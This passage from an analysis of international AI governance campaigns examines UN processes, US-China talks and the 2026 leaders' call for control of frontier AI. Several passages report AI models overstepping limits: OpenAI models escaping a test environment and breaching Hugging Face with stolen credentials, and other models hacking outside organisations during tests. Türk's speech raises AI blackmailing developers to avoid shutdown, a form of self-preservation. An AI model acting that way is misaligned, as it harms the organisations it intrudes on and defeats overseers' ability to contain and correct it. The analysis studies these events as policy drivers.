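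Next, the organisers wanted a brief on red lines from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel in 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members, whom Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Some members had ties to the campaign, including Yoshua Bengio, who became a co-chair of the panel. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) names two Chinese members, one of whom, Song Haitao, heads an AI research institute in Shanghai that signed the Global Call.

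The panel is not known to have written the brief. Its members warned in their first report that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Global Issues. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) noted that in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, they said current safeguards were "unravelling". These findings describe dangers, while a list of things to prohibit comes close to prescribing policy, and the Assembly had asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. The organisers had worded their request to fit, asking only for "scientific consensus on technically clear and verifiable red lines", but even deciding which lines inspectors could verify would have involved the panel in an argument between governments.

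The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had wanted it to lead a worldwide consultation and summarise a set of red lines in an outcome document. Guterres instead announced several initiatives of his own. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists them as an AI Child Safety Pledge, a network for building AI capacity, a global fund for AI, and a scheme for environmental transparency. Only the pledge contains prohibitions. Under it, companies would not release a system that children can use without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight, or let their AI generate sexual images of children. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to human help.

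The pledge overlaps with the campaign's example red line on children's safety, but it creates no legal duty, and Guterres was still asking governments to adopt it. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

The last step was a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial launch of treaty talks by the end of 2026. Neither had happened by the first week of December, and nobody had announced a text that would change this before the new year. Governments had not met the deadline, even on the organisers' modest reading of it.

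Governments did adopt some related texts. In late 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. At the Bridgetown summit Guterres asked for a framework within a year. The closest thing to a negotiating mandate was the agreement by CCW members to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. That process began more than a decade before the Global Call and does not cover frontier models.

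### A divided vote on a mild text

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue but contains no red lines. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, its sponsors oppose the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, want wider access for developing nations, and exclude military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

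The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian reports give 42. The Russian agency TASS named Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Switzerland and Norway.

Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, interpreted the vote as a deep split over who has the authority to make AI rules. Delegates' stated reasons suggest a narrower disagreement. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others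 to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Many of these governments had supported the panel in February, and several had spent the autumn asking for more international control of AI. A vote against this Russian text is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a different one.

For campaigners the vote is still a warning. The Assembly can pass a resolution by a simple majority of those voting, so 79 votes were enough, but a resolution that split the membership this way would carry little weight with the companies or Washington. A text on red lines would need the Europeans and Canadians on the same side as Brazil, India and Mexico. That is possible, because 117 states voted for the panel and more than 160 have voted for talks on autonomous weapons. Getting that agreement probably depends on who writes the draft and whether it offers developing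 countries any of the access to technology they had just voted for.

### What each forum can do

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Access for NGOs | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions | Accredited groups can attend and lobby | One autumn for a resolution | Resolutions only recommend, but the Assembly can open treaty talks |
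| AI summits | States and companies that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | At the host's invitation | Four between November 2023 and February 2026 | None so far |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | Consultation, with no seat in the talks | Yearly | None |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Depends heavily on the host | Yearly | None |
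| US–China channel | Two states | Both must agree | None known | Three leaders' meetings in 2026 | Could produce a treaty, but has not |

The Assembly is not always as slow as its reputation suggests. Negotiators finished the nuclear ban treaty seven months after the Assembly voted in December 2016 to open talks. They could move so fast because the states with nuclear weapons stayed away. The Assembly could probably produce an AI treaty without the United States about as quickly, if enough governments wanted one.

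The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto there. So far, the Council's work on AI has mainly been hearing speakers, including Bengio in 2025 and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in 2026.

AI summits have brought companies and governments together, which helps explain why the Seoul pledges came from a summit. A government that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to sign it without stopping others from signing, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. Declarations are therefore hard to block, but governments can easily ignore them. The host also sets the agenda, so a campaign that succeeds with one host has to start again with the next.

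The United States could block action in the G7, which seems the natural forum for a coalition of rich democracies, because the group decides by consensus and the United States is a member. The G7's small size also hurts its legitimacy. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took no part in any of seven leading AI governance initiatives, most of which began among rich countries. The G20 is broader and includes China, but the American chairmanship in 2026 made it useless for this purpose.

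NGOs have had the most influence at the UN, though some of the evidence comes from the NGOs themselves. Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy report that the center proposed an international panel to the UN's advisory body and that its plan informed the body's recommendations. Others were proposing a panel modelled on the UN's climate panel at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the center contributed. Formal access can also mean little without money to attend. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funding for the poorest countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. If their governments cannot afford to attend, their NGOs will find it even harder.

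### What Washington rejects and what Beijing supports

In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN. The American one, adopted in March, described AI governance as an evolving area that needed further discussion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese one, adopted in July, was about the gap in AI technology between rich and poor countries.

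The Trump administration reversed the American position. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the scientific panel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). An American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Officials who objected to a group of scientists who write reports would not accept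 a UN inspectorate.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The Global Call's organisers nevertheless list Vance among political leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". His government's votes are better evidence of its policy than any remark Vance made.

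China's government has consistently preferred the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussing a new international AI institution within the UN framework. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for the subject, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. At the Security Council in September 2026, Fu asked for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony" (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). A month later Beijing published its "Xiong'an Vision" for global governance, which Mills writes combines UN-centred regulation with more sharing of open-source AI for developing countries.

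This position has required little of China so far. The UN texts it supports are mostly about access, capacity and the UN's central role, and none would require a Chinese laboratory to stop anything or admit an inspector. China has also abstained on the resolutions about autonomous weapons, whose demands are more specific. In July 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, so it is not committed only to the UN. Campaigners can use China's statements for accountability politics, but they should not count China as a supporter of red lines until it accepts one that binds its own companies.

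The American objection is also limited to international bodies with authority over the United States. Trump's officials have been willing to discuss AI risks directly with China, and did so at every meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which is the only AI red line they have both accepted in writing. It covers only the decision to launch, so a country could still let AI interpret radar data or recommend targets to the person who decides. It also includes no way to check compliance, though neither side has an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision.

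The channel then went quiet until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. That summer, former American officials defended the idea, saying talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, the two countries' teams discussed AI during their trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Days later Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

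The name is misleading because the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds humans. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This usage is also a problem for the Future of Life Institute, because to the administration a prohibition on superintelligence would mean a prohibition on AI.

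Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue should protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). None of this prohibits anything, but a warning line is useful even without agreed limits, because an attack by a runaway AI agent could look like an attack by the country it came from.

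A possible second red line came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it that Bessent gave in one interview. The first, that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, would rule out most autonomous weapons. The second, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would allow a drone to choose and kill its own targets if a general had ordered the offensive. Both versions require only that a human is "involved", which is weaker than requiring human control.

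Outsiders have little to check these versions against. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi spoke more generally of guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI always under human control. The 2024 sentence was narrower than what Bessent described, but it is more useful because anyone can quote it.

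Campaigners had no known role in any of these meetings. The talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the Treasury secretary has been their public face on the American side. Neither government is reported to have invited NGOs or published an agenda. Any influence campaigners had was indirect, through the scientists' dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai or through former officials such as those who spoke up in July. Those former officials argued from American security interests, which is probably the only kind of argument that works in this forum.

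Talks between Washington and Beijing also depend on relations that could sour quickly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant to reassure, but the remark also suggests that little of this goodwill would survive a change of leader.

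### Where a red line could start

Supporters of starting at the UN cite its legitimacy. Every state has a vote there, states that will mostly buy AI rather than build it can help write the rules, and no single government can stop the Assembly from opening negotiations. The Assembly could also adopt a resolution on its own against AI-generated sexual images of children or AI control of nuclear launches. The case for the UN is much weaker for a limit on self-improving systems, because the United States would stay out. The UN is also about to lose Guterres, who has promoted AI governance more than any other official there.

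A coalition of willing states could move faster and write a more precise text, since unwilling states would not be there to weaken it. But most of the states readiest to accept limits have nothing to limit. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, suggested a better principle for choosing members. In September 2026 he asked governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That principle would bring in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a UN treaty would leave it out, while Beijing would probably refuse to join any coalition that treated Taiwan as a state.

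The precedent for starting with the great powers is the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After years of stalled talks in larger forums, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks in July 1963, and more than a hundred states had signed it by the end of the year. Campaigners were not at the Moscow talks either, but public alarm about radioactive fallout had made a ban attractive to the three governments. The treaty also shows the limits of this approach. It did not cover underground tests, which the two main powers wanted to continue, and France and China refused to sign because they were still developing nuclear weapons. A country that hoped to catch up in AI would have the same reason to stay out of a deal between Washington and Beijing.

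For a limit on self-improving AI, talks between the two main powers still look like the best place to start, because no other forum could bind the companies concerned. The UN would then be the place to extend the deal to everyone else and to settle what poorer countries get in return. Campaigners who accept this have to try to influence talks they cannot join. Their most practical request may be for both governments to publish what they agreed in Shenzhen. Neither government would lose much by doing so if Bessent's account is accurate, and campaigners could then hold both to the published wording.

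## The leaders' call of September 2026 and what moved governments

In September 2026, leaders of twenty countries outside the US-China talks published a joint position on frontier AI. No other group of serving leaders has come as close to the campaigns' demands, so the position is the best available test of whether the campaigns influenced any government.

### Three requests

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the text at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has fewer than 300 words. Its signatories say that AI could improve lives and strengthen economies but also carries serious risks, and that it "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make three requests:

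1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

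As Hindustan Times pointed out, the leaders did not create an agency, define the thresholds or bind anyone. Their first request, for mandatory testing, is also odd because the signatories themselves have the power to require it of companies. Eight of their countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

The third request is milder than some readers may have thought. In the English text, the institution would convene states when a threshold is crossed, so a laboratory could reach one without anybody doing anything wrong. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, included a news agency's summary in which the institution would summon states *that cross* the thresholds. That would make a threshold a limit that a state can break, much like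 a red line.

### Twenty countries and 22 names

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, and the list from the Norwegian prime minister's office, published by NRK, has the same 22 names. Finland accounts for two because both President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and several news outlets reported 22 countries instead of 22 leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, probably because it counted Finland twice.

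Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. No Latin American or South Asian leader signed.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Italy and Poland did not sign. Some accounts listed France as a signatory, perhaps because President Emmanuel Macron was arguing for stronger controls at the UN that same week. His name is on neither government's list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* stated in its headline that France had not signed. Britain's absence may not be a rejection, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Støre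 hoped Britain would do so.

### The Paris Call

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders left their list open for others. France produced its own text seven weeks later, after Macron held a video meeting with about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) say they want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

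According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the signatories support independently evaluating advanced models and publishing the results in a standard form, without sensitive details. They also want common standards for reporting incidents. They call on developers to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to build ways to shut models down when necessary.

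France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed. All but France had already signed the September call, so 21 states support at least one of the two texts. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but their governments did not sign.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which had started the Global Call, complained that the new text lacked teeth. One of the Global Call's example red lines, for instance, would forbid systems that people cannot immediately shut down. In Paris the companies promised to build a shutdown switch, but they faced no penalty if the switch did not work, so they risked little by signing.

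### What the leaders took and what they left out

Gizmodo quoted the Global Call's organisers as wanting any agreement to have three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee implementation. The September signatories asked for work on verification and an institution but left out prohibitions. The table compares their text with earlier campaign demands and with proposals from governments and companies.

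| Demand | In the leaders' call | Earlier campaign source | Earlier source outside the campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, by companies | Scientists' dialogue, London, 2026 | Governments at Seoul, 2024 |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, with sufficient access | Scientists' dialogue, Venice, 2024 | Amodei, September 2026 |
| Sharing of incident reports | Yes | Scientists' dialogue, Venice, 2024 | G7 discussions, 2026 |
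| International institution | Yes, to explore | Global Call; Venice, 2024 | China's governance initiative, 2023 |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, as a reason to convene | Scientists' dialogue, London, 2026 | Governments at Seoul, 2024 |
| Access for all regions | Yes, to expertise and evaluation | Southern civil society groups, 2026 | UN resolution sponsored by China, 2024 |
| General list of prohibitions | No | Global Call, 2025 | None |
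| Pause or slowdown | No | FLI, 2023 | Amodei, September 2026 |
| Deadline | No | Global Call, 2025 | None |

Everything the leaders adopted had already been proposed by a government or a company as well as by campaigners. At Seoul in 2024, for example, 27 governments and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible testing regimes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The G7 discussed incident sharing under France's presidency, Brookings reported. The leaders' text omits the demands that only campaigners had made, a general list of prohibitions and a deadline. Its content therefore gives no sign that the leaders borrowed from the campaigns.

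The organisers deliberately left a slowdown out of the leaders' call. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb told POLITICO that he and Støre did not take a catastrophist view of AI. He said he was worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems, which are also three of the six domains that the Global Call's organisers drew from their workshops. He personally preferred a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

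Støre came closer to asking for restraint in the statement that accompanied the launch, saying that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control. The call itself did not include this requirement, which would have raised the question of who sets the pace.

### Criticism from two directions

FLI and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch both thought the leaders had asked for too little, though they usually warn about different dangers. FLI usually warns about extinction, and AlgorithmWatch about harm from the automated systems that governments and companies already use.

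cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp. He welcomed the effort but said that politicians were losing control of the companies, and not of the technology. Negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European AI law and existing laws against hacking now, and thought that the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

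Aguirre, then FLI's chief executive, welcomed the week's appeals for coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions, and asked every country to license AI companies. FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, replied to the leaders on 28 September. In his headline, he demanded pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, a subject the leaders had not mentioned.

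The two groups agree on more than one would expect, since both want executives to face criminal liability. Spielkamp's proposal has the advantage of requiring no negotiation. But prosecutors act mostly after harm has happened, and a self-improving system might harm no one until it was too late to prosecute, which is a reason to prefer FLI's licences. Neither proposal solves the leaders' own problem, which is that most of them have no frontier developer to license or prosecute.

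### Whether the words "red lines" travelled

On 7 September, two weeks before the launch, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked for more. He told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that the countries hosting AI development, and those in its supply chains, should agree on red lines for what AI must never do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". He also complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI".

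Like the Global Call, Türk used the term "red lines" for limits on AI in general, not only on weapons, and asked for independent verification. His examples of escape from a test environment and blackmail are not among those the Global Call's organisers offer, although blackmail is related to their line on shutdown. He seems to have taken these examples from recent incidents and developers' published tests. His complaint about a handful of men is about concentrated power, a subject human rights officials would raise without prompting.

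Türk's use of the phrase "red lines" is poor evidence of where he got the idea. Diplomats have long used it, the Beijing scientists applied it to AI in 2024, and Computer Weekly used it in a headline about Seoul, where governments were discussing thresholds. A speech crediting the Global Call, or a record of Türk's staff attending one of its workshops, would be much better evidence. The organisers name UNESCO among the participants but no other UN body.

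Whatever its source, the phrase does not appear in the leaders' text. Their "capability thresholds" sound similar, but crossing one would only lead to a meeting. Türk could speak more freely because he governs no country, and his proposal was aimed at states that had reasons to refuse it. On this evidence, the campaigns' vocabulary may have influenced UN officials, but there is no sign of it in what governments agreed.

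### How process tracing works

Researchers cannot run an experiment to learn why a one-time event happened, but they can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence each step should have left if the claim were true. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of test. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. For instance, if campaigners caused the leaders' call, they must have reached Støre, Stubb or their staff, directly or through others, before 21 September. Passing this test proves little, because many people reached them. In a smoking-gun test, passing nearly proves the claim, but failing barely weakens it. An example would be finding an email in which an NGO supplied a sentence that later appeared in the call.

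The method is only informative if one also tests the rival explanations. Five are worth considering here.

| Possible cause | Evidence it should have left |
|---|---|
| Scientists and NGOs | Contact with the drafters; wording found only in campaign texts; credit from officials; action soon after a campaign's launch |
| Warnings from AI executives | Leaders citing them before the text existed; action within days |
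| The breach of Hugging Face | A description of it in the text; action in late July or August |
| Public opinion | Leaders citing polls, voters or parliamentary pressure |
| States' own interest in access and security | Requests that benefit the signatories; separate deals on the same subjects |

### The executives and the breach

The evidence of influence on governments is strongest for the executives' warnings. On 16 September, five days before the launch, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried an interview Støre gave to the news agency NTB. He said that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made, the government would have stepped in. He found it very thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were now warning about their own work. He said he was in close contact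 with colleagues abroad about how to respond politically and was prepared to discuss it at the General Assembly the following week.

After the launch, Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from AI company representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). This is strong, though not conclusive, evidence of what prompted the call, because he gave his reason before there was a published text to justify. The timing also fits, since Dario Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, nine days before the call.

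*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes how the coalition formed. Støre said he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on a French archipelago off Newfoundland. His quick reply suggests that he had already thought about the subject and that Canada had its own reasons for joining.

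Politicians can also give a reason because they expect their audience to accept it. Citing company heads protected Støre from looking alarmist or hostile to business better than citing a campaign would have. But his account is consistent across several interviews, and the call mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The finding is strong for Støre and weaker for Stubb, whose office listed researchers and experts alongside company heads. The other signatories' reasons are mostly unknown.

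The breach of Hugging Face was also part of the background to the call. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of an internal test environment. According to Fortune (2026), they used an unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which matches the steps of the breach, though they named neither company. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during tests, which may be why the leaders wrote of systems in the plural.

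The leaders' call came two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. If the breach alone had been enough, a joint response would probably have come in August, though the summer break and the date of the General Assembly could explain part of the delay. Amodei gave the breach as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace, so it reached the leaders both directly and through him, which makes it hard to say how much the breach and the executives' warnings each contributed. Most likely, the breach made the danger concrete and the warnings determined when leaders acted.

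### Scientists and NGOs

The campaigns had contact with Støre before the call, which was necessary for them to influence him but does not prove that they did. In September 2024 he opened an AI seminar at the University of Oslo. In his speech, *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar* (Støre, 2024), he said he was especially honoured to have "Professor Russell" there. This was probably Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley centre later helped to organise the Global Call. Støre named control as one of four subjects he wanted to discuss, and said he wanted 80 per cent of Norway's public sector to have adopted AI by the end of 2025. He had probably heard the scientists' case by the time of the seminar, but he did not ask other governments to act until two years later.

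A second possible route is through Gro Harlem Brundtland, who signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) in March. She once led Støre's Labour Party, and he was her chief of staff at the World Health Organization. He has very likely heard her views on AI, but there is no known evidence that she influenced the call.

The Global Call's organisers say that officials from Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part in its workshops. Three of those seven countries signed the leaders' call, compared with 17 of the other 186 UN members, or about 9 per cent. This is weak evidence that the workshops had an effect, because governments that send officials to an AI workshop already have AI policy staff and would be likelier to join any such initiative. The sample is also very small, and neither Norway nor Finland, which started the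 leaders' call, is on the organisers' list.

Scientists also advise governments through the UN's scientific panel, whose co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, has signed several campaign texts. The panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control on the day the call was launched, and António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief could have influenced the call's drafters only if they had seen it in advance.

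It is more plausible that campaigners influenced Støre indirectly, by helping AI company employees speak out. The NTB story that reported his calls abroad also mentioned the letter signed by more than a thousand of these employees. Encode, which had signed the Global Call, helped organise that letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the employees who signed "don't want a pause", and the leaders did not ask for one either. The evidence is weakest on whether the letter influenced the executives. Amodei attributed his essay to the acceleration of AI progress and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and he might have written it without the letter.

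The timing suggests that the campaigns did not prompt the leaders to act. The Global Call appeared in September 2025 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, but these leaders acted almost a year after that, within days of the executives' warnings. The campaigns could still have had a slower influence, by making the idea of international oversight familiar enough for leaders to adopt it quickly in a crisis. Political scientists take this kind of influence seriously, but it is very hard to test, because every participant could have absorbed the same idea from science fiction, the press or the UN, where Guterres was already warning about AI in 2017, according to a United Nations timeline.

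### Public opinion and the interests of states

There is almost no evidence on the role of public opinion. The Elders appealed to "public concern" in March, but the September signatories did not mention voters or polls. FLI's polls covered Americans, whose government did not join the call. Norwegian or Finnish leaders may well have seen private polling or worried about their voters, and the lack of any mention in a diplomatic text does not rule this out. To find out, a researcher would need national surveys from before and after the summer and some sign that a leader had read them.

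There is more evidence for self-interest. When Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was asked on NRK what an appeal could change, he conceded that the question was fair but saw no other solution when a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier. An institution with access to frontier models would give countries like Norway information about systems they cannot inspect themselves. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, said he wanted to harness AI for his people but that its risks crossed borders. Kenya and South Africa in particular would benefit if every region had access to expertise, as the leaders requested.

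Norway's later conduct fits the same interest. In October its government was working on an AI safety strategy, and a headline in Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) was about the risk of the country falling further behind. In November Norway and Britain agreed to explore cooperation on AI computing, sharing knowledge about advanced systems, and jointly developing defence applications (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). A government that wants AI for defence and more computing power is unlikely to support a general halt, which helps explain why the September text does not include one.

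Self-interest also helps explain who signed, since none of the signatories governs a country with a leading frontier developer. It cannot explain the timing of the call, because these countries had the same interests a year earlier. It also doesn't rule out the campaigns' influence, since Haas argued that experts help governments work out what their interests are. But if scientists had done this for Norway, one would expect to find briefings or commissioned reports that show the government's view changing.

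Some of the missing evidence may be obtainable, because Norwegian ministries have to keep public registers of their correspondence and anyone can request the documents. Letters and drafts from August and September 2026 could show whether an NGO had sent the prime minister's office anything resembling the final text. Text messages between leaders, which seem to have mattered more, will be harder to get.

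### The call on the norm life cycle

The September call has the support of 20 states, or 21 if France's Paris text is counted. That is less than a third of the 65 or so at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. These governments support only a general principle of human control and some steps towards oversight, so the call adds no states to the number backing a rule that forbids a specific kind of frontier system.

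The group's composition is a little better. The Netherlands, arguably a critical state because of its chipmaking machines, signed both texts. The United States and China signed neither, though Stubb hopes to bring them in.

Finnemore and Sikkink's other sign of a norm is that governments which act against it feel obliged to explain themselves. The American government shows little embarrassment. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. Britain is more ambiguous because Burnham did not sign but promised an agreement of his own. He may have wanted to lead, or he may have thought that a government with a large AI industry could not be seen doing nothing. The second motive would mean there is some pressure even on a government that stays out.

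The call therefore belongs to the first stage, emergence, but its norm entrepreneurs are unusual. In the theory, activists persuade governments, which then put pressure on companies. Here company executives did much of the persuading, and Stubb and Støre became norm entrepreneurs themselves by recruiting other leaders. As national leaders, they can show they mean it simply by making testing before release compulsory at home. Norway's safety strategy will be an early sign of whether Støre does so.
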